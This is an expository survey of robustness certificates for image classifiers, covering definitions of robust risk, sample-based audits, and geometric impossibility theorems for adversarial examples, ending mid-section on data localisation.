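# Why robustness certificates need assumptions about the data: impossibility results and what they leave possible

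## What a robustness certificate says, and where impossibility can enter

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that no small change to an input will make a classifier wrong. A classifier is any function that assigns labels to inputs, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Interest in these guarantees grew out of a 2013 finding. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising a neural network's prediction error, can make the network misclassify it. The same change can also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

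*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can change a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of d input numbers. An attacker can raise each number with a positive weight by r and lower each number with a negative weight by r. This shifts the sum by r times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so if the average size of the weights stays the same, the shift grows in proportion to d. The paper also reports changing the network GoogLeNet's answer on a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, with steps the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

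Many defences followed, and attackers broke many of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that testing a defence against known attacks can show only that those specific attacks failed to find an adversarial example. A certificate covers every attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has invented yet.

Theorists have proved separate limits on whether a robust classifier exists, whether anyone can learn one from data, and whether anyone can check a classifier already in hand. Together, these results do not prove that certification is impossible, and at least one useful form of checking needs no assumption about the shape of the data.

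### Perturbation sets and per-input certificates

A certificate must specify in advance what the attacker may do. The perturbation set of an input x contains the altered versions the attacker may choose from, usually all points within distance r of x. Distance depends on the norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any one coordinate. In two dimensions, the corresponding sets are a diamond, a disc and a square. For strings of bits, the natural choice is the Hamming distance, the number of flipped bits.

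On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1 lets the attacker change one pixel by 255 (its full range), ten pixels by 80 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each, as Cohen and colleagues point out. A change within this radius can therefore be conspicuous in one place or nearly invisible when spread over many pixels. Attacks outside this radius, such as rotating the photograph, can succeed without contradicting the certificate.

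A per-input certificate guarantees that the prediction at one input does not change anywhere in its perturbation set. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes how verifiers check this. A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. For a correctly classified input, the verification problem is to find the smallest lead of the correct class's score over each other class's score within the perturbation set. If every lead is positive, no permitted change can alter the prediction. A complete (or exact) verifier solves this problem, so if it does not certify an input, an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the lead, so it may also fail to certify a robust input because the bound is loose. Some verifiers use random sampling and have a small chance, say 0.1%, of certifying a vulnerable input.

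If a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, then the input x lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from the decision boundary, and no shorter perturbation can change the prediction.

This definition does not involve a data distribution. A per-input certificate describes one function near one point, so it holds whether such inputs are common or never occur. It guarantees only that the label is stable, so a classifier that gives a panda the same wrong label throughout the ball still qualifies for a certificate.

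Certifying that the label is correct requires more assumptions. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) develops these stronger certificates, each of which is a subset of the training data that proves x must have label y. The proof is valid only if the true rule belongs to a known class and at most a stated number of training points are corrupt. If the true rule could be any function, the labels of other points would not determine the label of x.

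### Two definitions of robust risk

Users of a classifier care about the whole stream of inputs, so the theory works with the robust risk: the probability that a random example can be perturbed, within its perturbation set, so that the classifier errs. The difficulty is in the word "errs". Write h for the classifier and c for the true rule, and suppose the attacker moves x to z. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two readings:

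- Constant-in-the-ball robustness counts an error when h(z) ≠ c(x). The prediction must equal the original point's label throughout the perturbation set.
- Exact-in-the-ball robustness counts an error when h(z) ≠ c(z). The prediction must equal the true label of each perturbed point, which may differ from the original label.

A small example on the number line shows how they differ. Suppose half of all inputs are at 0 and half are at 3, and the attacker can move an input by r = 1. The true label is negative below 0.5 and positive from 0.5 upwards, but a learned classifier switches from negative to positive at 1.5.

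| | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier (switch at 1.5) | 0 | 1/2 |
| True rule (switch at 0.5) | 1/2 | 0 |

The learned classifier's output doesn't change between −1 and 1 or between 2 and 4, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is zero. The true rule fails under this definition on every input at 0, because the attacker can move the input to 0.7, where the true label is positive. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the learned classifier fails on those inputs instead, because it still answers "negative" at 0.7, so the two definitions rank the classifiers in opposite order.

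The disagreement can be as large as possible. A parity rule labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones among certain chosen positions is odd. Flipping one chosen bit always reverses the label, so, as Gourdeau and colleagues point out, the true rule has constant-in-the-ball risk 1 under any distribution against an attacker who can flip one bit. On uniformly random strings, a classifier that ignores its input has risk 1/2, which is lower than the true rule's. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, produce the same effect on the interval from 0 to 1 by alternating the labels in stripes of width r. The perfect classifier then has 0% ordinary error and 100% robust error, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% on both.

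Under milder rules, the true rule can also have a higher risk than a constant answer. For the rule "these k bits are all 1" on random strings, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) calculates the true rule's risk against one flip as (k + 1)/2^k. Always answering "no" has risk 1/2^k. With k = 3, the true rule's risk is 1/2 and the constant answer's is 1/8.

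The constant-in-the-ball definition can still be a reasonable choice. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) adds a third definition, which compares h(z) with the classifier's original answer h(x) and so matches the per-input certificate. It shows that all three definitions coincide if the classifier is right on the original inputs and the true label never changes within a perturbation set. It is sensible to assume that tiny changes to a photograph leave its true label the same. Gourdeau's thesis contrasts the boats and dogs of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a little ink can turn a one into a seven.

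Constant-in-the-ball risk is also easier to evaluate. It requires only an example's known label and access to h, whereas exact-in-the-ball risk requires true labels at points that nobody has labelled. Partly for that reason, most of the literature uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, and "robust risk" without a qualifier refers to it.

### The error region and the margin area

Constant-in-the-ball risk has two sources, and Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, separate them. The error region contains the examples that the classifier gets wrong with no attacker present. The margin area contains the inputs that have a differently classified point within their perturbation set, in other words those near the decision boundary. An example counts towards the robust risk if it lies in either, so

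robust risk = P(error region or margin area).

A classifier's error region and margin area can overlap, and the amount of overlap affects its robust risk. Ashtiani and colleagues construct a domain of seven points with two classifiers, each with an error region of weight 1/3 and a margin area of weight 1/3. For one classifier, all the probability mass in one region also lies in the other, so its robust risk is 1/3. For the other, the regions overlap only in part, and its robust risk is 1/2. On a second distribution, the classifiers swap robust risks while all four weights stay the same. Knowing these weights exactly is therefore not enough to tell which classifier is better.

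Zhang and colleagues avoid the overlap by including only correctly classified examples near the boundary in what they call boundary error. Robust risk is then the sum of natural error and boundary error. This version is convenient for training, but the overlapping version shows more clearly what information each part requires. Measuring the error region takes labelled examples, while the margin area depends only on the classifier and where the inputs fall, so it can be measured with unlabelled data.

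### A population certificate with no assumption about the data

A population certificate is a guaranteed upper bound on the robust risk over the whole data distribution. Suppose an auditor has a finished classifier and an exact verifier for it. The auditor draws m labelled examples independently from the distribution and runs the verifier on each, recording 1 if some permitted perturbation produces a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The average of these records estimates the robust risk, with some sampling error.

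Hoeffding's inequality answers this for any average of independent quantities between 0 and 1. In the form that *ProTIP* (2024) gives, with confidence 1 − σ the average lies within

ε = √( ln(2/σ) / (2m) )

of the true value. Setting ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.05 and solving for m gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,445 examples. If the verifier finds 2,767 of them vulnerable, which is 15%, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the robust risk lies between 14% and 16%.

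The formula does not depend on the input dimension d, the size of the network, or any property of the distribution. The audit needs 18,445 examples whether the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube or packed into a few tight clusters. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001, however, takes a hundred times as many examples, about 1.84 million. The blanket claim that certification is statistically impossible without assumptions about the data is therefore false. For a linear classifier with known weights and ℓ2 perturbations, the whole audit is practical on a laptop, because checking each example takes only one evaluation of the distance formula.

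The guarantee holds only if the examples come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used and the classifier is fixed before the auditor draws them. The audit measures only constant-in-the-ball risk. It may well give a very precise estimate of a high robust risk, such as 90%.

Exact verification is the hardest condition to meet. Li and colleagues note that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, and that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the true robust radius. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the complete methods in use require computation that grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit at networks of about 100,000 activations.

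The field has since progressed unevenly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters among its benchmarks, but some of that network's test cases let the attacker change only one pixel. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of clean images correctly, because their proposers had to shrink them to make verification feasible. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

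The word "exact" also needs qualifying, because many verifiers assume real-number arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds. For 2026, the organisers tightened their rule so that a counterexample counts as a full refutation only if a fixed reference run of the network confirms it with no tolerance. They concede that verdicts on cases very close to a decision boundary can still depend on numerical details of the run.

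If the verifier is incomplete, the auditor counts every undecided example as vulnerable, which still gives a valid upper bound on the robust risk, though a looser one. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses a similar approach for random perturbations. It takes the fraction of a calibration set that has per-example certificates, subtracts the Hoeffding error, and multiplies by a factor that accounts for the failures each certificate allows. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also tests individual inputs and combines the results into bounds for the distribution. A weak verifier may give a bound near 100%, which is useless, and more data will not help because the verifier is the cause.

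### Samples, PAC learning and VC dimension

Auditing a fixed classifier is much easier than finding a good one. A sample is a finite list of labelled examples drawn independently from the distribution. If a learner uses the sample to choose its classifier, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to that classifier, because among many candidates some will make few errors on the sample by chance. For example, a classifier that memorises the sample makes no errors on it but may be useless on other examples.

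In Leslie Valiant's framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner given enough examples must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is at most ε. "Probably" allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" for a small remaining error. The framework is distribution-free, meaning that the guarantee holds for every data distribution, as long as training and test examples come from the same one.

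The number of examples a learner needs depends on how rich the class of candidate classifiers is. For a finite class of N candidates that contains the true rule, a learner that fits its sample perfectly needs at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 1% error and 95% confidence, this is roughly 1,700 examples.

Most classes of interest are infinite, and the relevant measure for them is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split some sets of three points in all eight ways, but they cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it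 from them. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. For ordinary accuracy, the necessary sample size grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and a class is learnable in the distribution-free sense exactly when that dimension is finite.

Robust learning replaces ordinary error with robust risk. Many of its positive results assume robust realizability, meaning that some classifier in the class under study has zero robust risk on the distribution. This is much stronger than assuming that an accurate classifier exists, as the parity rule shows.

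### Where impossibility does enter

Apart from the computing cost of exact verification, there are five distinct obstacles.

- No good classifier may exist. When data are spread out in high dimension, small perturbations can reach the errors of any classifier from almost everywhere. Overlapping classes are another cause: *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives a floor on robust error that no classifier can go below. A result such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is weaker in kind, since it concerns most networks of one architecture and leaves room for exceptions.
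- The labels near the data may be unknown. Two candidate rules can agree on every input that ever occurs and disagree one small step away. This obstacle belongs to exact-in-the-ball robustness, where the true label of the perturbed point matters.
- Learning may need too much data. A robust classifier can exist, and even belong to a simple class, while the sample needed to find it grows exponentially with the attacker's budget.
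- The classifier may be open only to queries. An auditor who can submit inputs and read labels, but cannot see the weights, may have no way to decide whether a given example is vulnerable, and the Hoeffding audit then has nothing to average.
- The certification method may lose strength with dimension. Randomized smoothing, for instance, certifies a classifier's majority vote over noisy copies of the input. It assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, but *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) shows that some noise levels shrink the range of classifiers that the vote can express. A poor certificate from such a method does not prove that the classifier is fragile.

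Any theorem of the form "every classifier can be attacked" also has to deal with a trivial exception, the constant classifier, which gives every input the same label. It has no decision boundary, so its margin area is empty and every input has a per-input certificate at every radius. For attacks that aim to change the prediction, *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) therefore limits its theorem to non-constant classifiers. Exact-in-the-ball robustness removes the exception, because the attacker can move an input to where the true label differs from the constant prediction.

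Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the robust risk of a constant classifier is the share of examples whose label differs from its output. That is 50% for two equally common classes and 99.9% for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The risk can be very low when all other classes are rare. If one file in a thousand is malware, a scanner that labels every file harmless has a robust risk of 0.1%. It would pass the audit with 18,445 examples without ever detecting malware.

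## Proofs from geometry: when data are spread out, every classifier can be attacked

For some data, no robust classifier exists, however much computing power or training data is available. In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved theorems of this kind for data spread out over a high-dimensional space. Their proofs are based on isoperimetry, the study of which shapes have the least boundary for their size.

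### Caps, hemispheres and neighbourhoods

Among all plane shapes with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Robustness proofs use a version of this isoperimetric fact that concerns neighbourhoods instead of perimeters. The r-neighbourhood of a set contains every point within distance r of it. If the set is the region where a classifier gives wrong answers, an attacker who can move an input by up to r succeeds exactly on the region's r-neighbourhood, so any lower bound on the neighbourhood's size is also a lower bound on the robust risk.

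The simplest case is the unit sphere, which consists of all lists of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. A cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, such as everything north of a line of latitude, and a hemisphere is a cap that covers half the sphere. We measure distance along the surface, in radians, and a set's neighbourhood is all the points within a given distance of it. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, caps have the smallest neighbourhoods, a result that goes back to Paul Lévy. Splitting the same area into many pieces, or giving it an irregular boundary, puts more of the remaining sphere within that distance.

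Any region that covers half the sphere therefore has an r-neighbourhood at least as large as a hemisphere's. On an ordinary globe, widening a hemisphere by 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) increases its share of the surface only from 50% to 55%. In high dimension, the same widening covers almost the whole sphere, because almost all of the surface lies close to the equator. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the height of a random point above or below the equator is typically about 1/√d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour image, that is 0.018. The height roughly follows a bell curve, so a point 0.1 radians north of the equator is more than five standard deviations from the mean. By symmetry, the same is true for every hemisphere.

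This is an example of concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions: almost all the probability mass lies close to any set of non-negligible mass.

### The theorem for the sphere

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this geometry to prove a theorem about classifiers. Each class has its own distribution on the sphere, and V is the peak density of that distribution relative to the uniform distribution. V is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and 1,000 for a class spread evenly over a thousandth of it. The theorem applies to any class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. This excludes at most one class, because two labels cannot both cover more than half.

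The proof takes four steps.

1. The classifier gives label c to at most half of the sphere, so the region with other labels covers at least half.
2. The r-neighbourhood of that other region is at least as large as a hemisphere's, which covers at least 1 − β·exp(−(d−1)r²/2) of the sphere, where β = √(π/8) ≈ 0.627.
3. An example of class c is safe only if it lies outside this neighbourhood. The safe points therefore cover at most β·exp(−(d−1)r²/2) of the sphere.
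4. The class puts at most V times as much probability on any set as the uniform distribution does, so a random example of the class is safe with probability at most V times that share.

A random example of class c is therefore misclassified or attackable with probability at least

1 − V·β·exp(−(d−1)r²/2).

The theorem uses constant-in-the-ball robustness and makes no assumption about the classifier's architecture, training or accuracy. The theorem also applies to a constant classifier, which misclassifies every example outside the class it predicts. The bound covers attacks measured in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ as well, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances between two points on the sphere never exceed the distance along the surface.

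For d = 3,072 and r = 0.1, the exponent is −15.4 and the exponential is about 2 in 10 million. Multiplying by β gives 1.3 in 10 million. If a class spreads evenly over the sphere, practically every example can therefore be attacked by a change one tenth as long as the input. At r = 0.01, the formula guarantees only that 46% of examples can be attacked.

### How slightly smaller than a hemisphere a class must be

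At r = 0.1, the bound falls to zero when the factor V reaches 7.4 million. A class has that density if it spreads evenly over a cap covering one part in 7.4 million of the sphere, but such a cap is nearly as wide as a hemisphere. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) approximates a single coordinate of a random point as normal with variance 1/d. A tail of one in 7.4 million begins 5.14 standard deviations out, and with d = 3,072 that is a coordinate of 5.14/√3,072 = 0.093. The cap contains everything more than 5.3 degrees north of the equator and reaches 84.7 degrees from the pole, compared with 90 for a hemisphere.

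The same calculation for other budgets, still with d = 3,072, gives:

| Budget r | Largest safe share, uniform class | V at which the bound is empty | Where a cap of that density begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (2.9°) | 1.3% | 74 | 2.3° above the equator |
| 0.1 (5.7°) | 1.3 in 10 million | 7.4 million | 5.3° above the equator |
| 0.2 (11.5°) | 1.3 in 10²⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 11.2° above the equator |

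The density V needed to make the bound vacuous grows very rapidly with dimension, while the edge of the cap lies slightly less than the attacker's budget r from the equator. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and r = 0.1, V would need to be a number with more than 300 digits, and the cap would still begin less than 6 degrees from the equator.

Suppose one class lies on a northern cap of the sphere, the other lies on the matching southern cap, and the classifier labels each point by its hemisphere. It makes no errors on unperturbed points. If the caps begin 5.3 degrees from the equator, an attacker with r = 0.1 can still push about 89% of the points across it, because almost all of a cap's area lies near its edge. If the caps begin at 5.7 degrees, the density ratio V rises to about 68 million and no attack succeeds. The theorem therefore depends heavily on its density assumption,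 since moving the edge by less than half a degree makes a perfectly robust classifier possible. In high dimension, a density ratio in the millions is also a poor guide to how tightly packed a class looks.

### From the sphere to the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for that case. Write U for the class's peak density, which is 1 for uniform data. For ℓ2 attacks the guaranteed probability is

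1 − U·exp(−πr²)/(2πr),

with the exponent as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected it from the original proof. The dimension has dropped out, but the cube itself grows: its diagonal is √d. With d = 3,072 a uniformly random point has length about 32, and a change of length 2 leaves at most 3 points in 10 million safe. A separate theorem covers attackers who may change a few pixel values by any amount. Changing 200 of the 3,072 values suffices for all but about 4 in a million points of a uniform class.

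The cube theorem gives very little for ℓ∞ attacks. With the common budget of 8/255 per pixel value, its bound is vacuous even for uniform data. A better proof would not help much, because some classifiers resist these attacks. If a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel value exceeds 0.5, an attacker with that budget can change its answer on only about 6% of uniformly random images, whatever the dimension. The classifier is also perfectly accurate if the two classes are the images on either side of that threshold. Whether every classifier can be attacked therefore depends on the norm as well as on the data.

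High dimension alone does not make data fragile either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension by b². They prove that the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every classifier grows by exactly a factor of b. The ℓ2 norm of the images also grows by a factor of b, so the change needed stays the same relative to the size of the image. The enlarged digits have many more coordinates but are no more spread out, because all pixels within a block must be identical.

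### Concentric spheres: errors and the distance to them

Gilmer and colleagues study a problem in which the classes are well apart. One class is uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The sphere theorem has no force here, because a good classifier gives the correct label to nearly all of the inner sphere, far more than half. Gilmer and colleagues instead assume that the classifier makes some errors there. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that it misclassifies. Caps are again the extreme case: of all error regions of size μ, a cap lies farthest away on average. The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

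Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations at which a bell curve has a tail of μ left.

This number grows very slowly as errors become rarer. With d = 500, the nearest error is at most 0.10 away on average when the error rate is 1%, and at most 0.28 away when the error rate is one in 10 billion. In the experiments, a network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

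Robustness here means exact-in-the-ball robustness, but the choice of definition makes no difference because an attack that stays on the inner sphere never changes the true label.

The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues does not limit a perfect classifier, and this problem has a simple one, which answers "outer" when the input's length exceeds 1.15. No change shorter than 0.15 alters its answer on any example. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also gives a method that builds a robust classifier for this problem from training points, and shows that it works for all but a tiny fraction of them. For imperfect classifiers, the theorem implies that improving robustness on such data requires a drastic reduction in error. Gilmer and colleagues did not find the same tight link between error and robustness on MNIST. There they could construct an error region of 1% at a mean distance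 of 6.59, while a trained network with 0.7% error had its errors at 1.3.

### Any concentrated space, including strings of bits

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, extends this reasoning from the sphere to any space with a distance and a probability distribution. The only quantity that matters is the concentration function α(r), the largest share of the distribution that can lie more than r away from a set holding at least half of it. When α(r) is small, almost all of the distribution lies within r of every such set.

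Suppose a classifier has ordinary error ε, and α(r₁) is smaller than ε. The first step is to show that more than half of all inputs lie within r₁ of an error. If they did not, the inputs farther than r₁ from every error would make up at least half of the distribution, so at most a share α(r₁) of all inputs would lie farther than r₁ from them. The errors make up a larger share, ε, so at least one error would lie within r₁ of these inputs, which is a contradiction. The second step is to widen the r₁-neighbourhood of the errors by r₂. Because this neighbourhood already holds more than half of the distribution, the wider one leaves out at most α(r₂). An attacker with budget r₁ + r₂ therefore succeeds on at least a share 1 − α(r₂) of inputs.

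The proof uses the exact-in-the-ball definition of robustness. Mathematicians had already bounded α for many spaces, so the theorem covers all of them, including spheres, Gaussian distributions, cubes, the set of all orderings of a list, and the group of rotations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) later applied the isoperimetry of the group of rotations to networks with random weights.

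The most concrete numbers are for bit strings under the Hamming distance. Diochnos and colleagues had studied uniformly random strings, where the sets with the smallest neighbourhoods are Hamming balls, which contain all strings within some number of flips of a central one. The number of ones in a random string of d bits has a standard deviation of √d/2, and a ball-shaped error region containing 1% of strings begins 2.33 standard deviations from the middle. About 1.17√d flips are therefore enough to raise the risk from 1% to 50%, and twice as many raise it to 99%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips.

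The more general theorem is slightly less precise but applies whenever the d features of an input are independent, whatever their distributions. With 10,000 such features, an attacker who can change 304 of them can raise a classifier's error from 1% to 99%. Very high accuracy offers little protection. If the attacker can change 1,000 of the 10,000 features, the classifier's ordinary error must be below about 7 in 10⁴⁴ before the bound allows half of the inputs to be safe.

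Independence is a strong condition, though. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, or neighbouring words in a sentence, are anything but independent.

### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a more plausible account of where images come from. A generative model draws a list of random numbers, called latent numbers, from a bell curve, and a function g turns the list into an image. They assume g is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving the latent numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t for some constant L. Only the latent numbers have to be spread out, so the images may occupy a thin, curved surface inside the cube.

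In the latent space, half-spaces take over the role of caps. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains this Gaussian form of isoperimetry: of all sets with a given probability, those on one side of a flat boundary have the smallest neighbourhoods. Every classifier of images divides the latent space into regions, one for each label, and a short latent step across a boundary becomes a small change to the image. If no label covers more than half of the distribution, a change of length at most r alters the prediction with probability at least

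1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(r/L)²/2).

At r = 2L this is 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on how many latent numbers there are. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent lists, that length is about the square root of the number of latent numbers. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then about 20% of an image's length for 100 latent numbers and 2% for 10,000.

A classifier with more classes is easier to attack, because each class occupies a smaller region and its inputs lie closer to the boundary. When L = 1 and the classes are equally common, a change of length 1 can alter the prediction for at least 68% of inputs with two classes and at least 89% with ten.

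An attack here succeeds if it changes the classifier's own answer, whatever the true label. An accurate classifier is therefore as exposed as a poor one, while a constant classifier can't be attacked because its answer never changes. If g preserves distances and the classifier's boundary is flat in the latent space, the attackable share of images exactly equals the general form of the bound. Fawzi and colleagues also show that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, a single change fools both with nearly the same probability as for one classifier, less 2δ.

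The attack produces images that g itself could have generated, so a defence that rejects unnatural inputs does not stop it. Letting the attacker also use images that g cannot generate helps little in the worst case. Any classifier can be modified to first replace each input with the nearest image that g can generate and then classify that image. If the original classifier withstands changes up to a certain size when the changed image must be one that g can generate, the modified classifier withstands any change less than half that size. The theorem establishes only that such a classifier exists, and finding the nearest generated image may be very hard.

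The experiments used images from a generator with 100 latent numbers in place of CIFAR-10. The bound implied that changes of 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Changes of only 0.2% fooled the most robust network that Fawzi and colleagues tested on a quarter of the images, so geometry accounted for very little of that network's weakness.

### Transport inequalities

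Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, brings the sphere, the cube and the smooth generator under a single condition on each class. The condition compares two measures of how far another distribution ν is from the class's own distribution. One is the transport distance: treat each distribution as a pile of sand, reshape one into the other as economically as possible, and take the root-mean-square distance that the grains travel. The other is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how improbable ν is from the class's point of view. The class satisfies the transport inequality with noise level σ if, for every ν,

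transport distance ≤ σ·√(2 × relative entropy).

To see why this endangers a classifier, let ν be the class's distribution restricted to the examples that the classifier gets wrong. If those make up a share ε of the class, the relative entropy is exactly ln(1/ε). The whole class can therefore move into its own error region with a root-mean-square step of at most

r* = σ·√(2·ln(1/ε)).

With 1% error, r* is about three times σ. Dohmatob's theorem also bounds the robust accuracy on the class by exp(−(r−r*)²/(2σ²)) once the attacker's budget r exceeds r*. This bound equals ε at r = 2r*, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on the class has at most 1% robust accuracy there. On the unit sphere with d = 3,072, σ is about 0.018, and robust accuracy is at most 1% at r = 0.11.

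The theorem applies constant-in-the-ball robustness to each class separately. It requires the classifier to have some ordinary error on the class, because r* goes to infinity, though very slowly, as ε goes to zero. A Gaussian class satisfies the inequality with σ equal to its largest standard deviation in any direction. A smooth map with constant L multiplies σ by at most L, so the theorem also covers the generator model.

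The paper's corollary for ℓ∞ attacks, which divides r* by √d, cannot hold for every classifier. One counterexample is a class with 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates and a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which gives it an error of 1%. The corollary would put its robust accuracy at r = 0.1 below one in a billion. But the attacker can shift the first coordinate by only 0.1, so its true robust accuracy is 98.7%. ℓ∞ attacks showed the same weakness on the cube.

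The transport inequality fails for a class that consists of two separate clumps, such as sevens with a crossbar and sevens without. Moving a small share s of the probability from one clump to the other gives a relative entropy of order s², so the right-hand side of the inequality shrinks in proportion to s. The transport distance shrinks only in proportion to √s, so the inequality fails for small enough s, whatever the value of σ. With such a class, a classifier's errors can all lie in one clump, too far away for an attack that starts from the other clump to reach them.

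### What the theorems take for granted about the data

Each of these results assumes something about the data: a bounded density, uniform spheres, a small concentration function, a smooth generator or a transport inequality. They therefore do not prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable in general, although they are often cited as proof of this. The theorems of Gilmer, Mahloujifar and Dohmatob do not apply to a perfect classifier, and Fawzi's does not apply to a constant one. Only the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to both, but its bound includes the density factor V.

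Most people believe that small changes never alter what a photograph shows, which conflicts with the assumption that photographs are evenly spread. Suppose the data are uniform on the sphere and the true rule labels the two hemispheres differently, so that each class has V = 2. The sphere theorem applies to the true rule as well as to any learned one, and with d = 3,072 all but about 3 in 10 million inputs lie within 0.1 of the opposite true class. Like the parity rule, this true rule is almost completely vulnerable under the constant-in-the-ball definition and has no risk under the exact-in-the-ball one. The same holds for any true rule that assigns one of two labels to every point of the sphere, at least for the class that covers less of the sphere and provided its density is moderate.

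Fawzi and colleagues' bound holds for any classifier, including a person. They conclude that if people withstand small changes to images, then no smooth generator with many latent variables can describe natural images.

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that images may lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the cube, which makes the density infinite and the bound empty. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel to thicken the surface and give the class some volume. Even then, the density can be very high. Spreading each of the 3,072 values of a single image evenly over a band of width 0.02 gives a density of 50 to the power 3,072. The cube bound is then empty until r exceeds 61, which is more than the longest distance in the cube, 55. A class contains many images and occupies more volume than this, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are packed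 tightly enough to leave the bound empty at the attack sizes they measured.

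## What data must look like for a robust classifier to exist

The theorems for spheres, cubes and smooth generators do not rule out a robust classifier when the data are tightly packed. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that such data are also necessary, in the sense that a classifier can have low robust risk only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability on a set of very small volume. They called this property concentration. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, renamed it localisation, because concentration of measure is a different property.

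The theorem is correct, but its condition excludes very little. The distance between the classes matters far more than their volume.

### Shrinking a region of the unit ball

Suppose that all inputs lie in the d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and that the attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to r. A class is localised if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability and

volume of S ≤ C·exp(−dr),

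where C is a constant. The theorem starts from a classifier with robust risk at most δ. It concludes that at least one class is localised with the same r and δ, where C is the volume of the region in which the classifier predicts that class. If there are K equally common classes, all of them are localised, with Kδ in place of δ.

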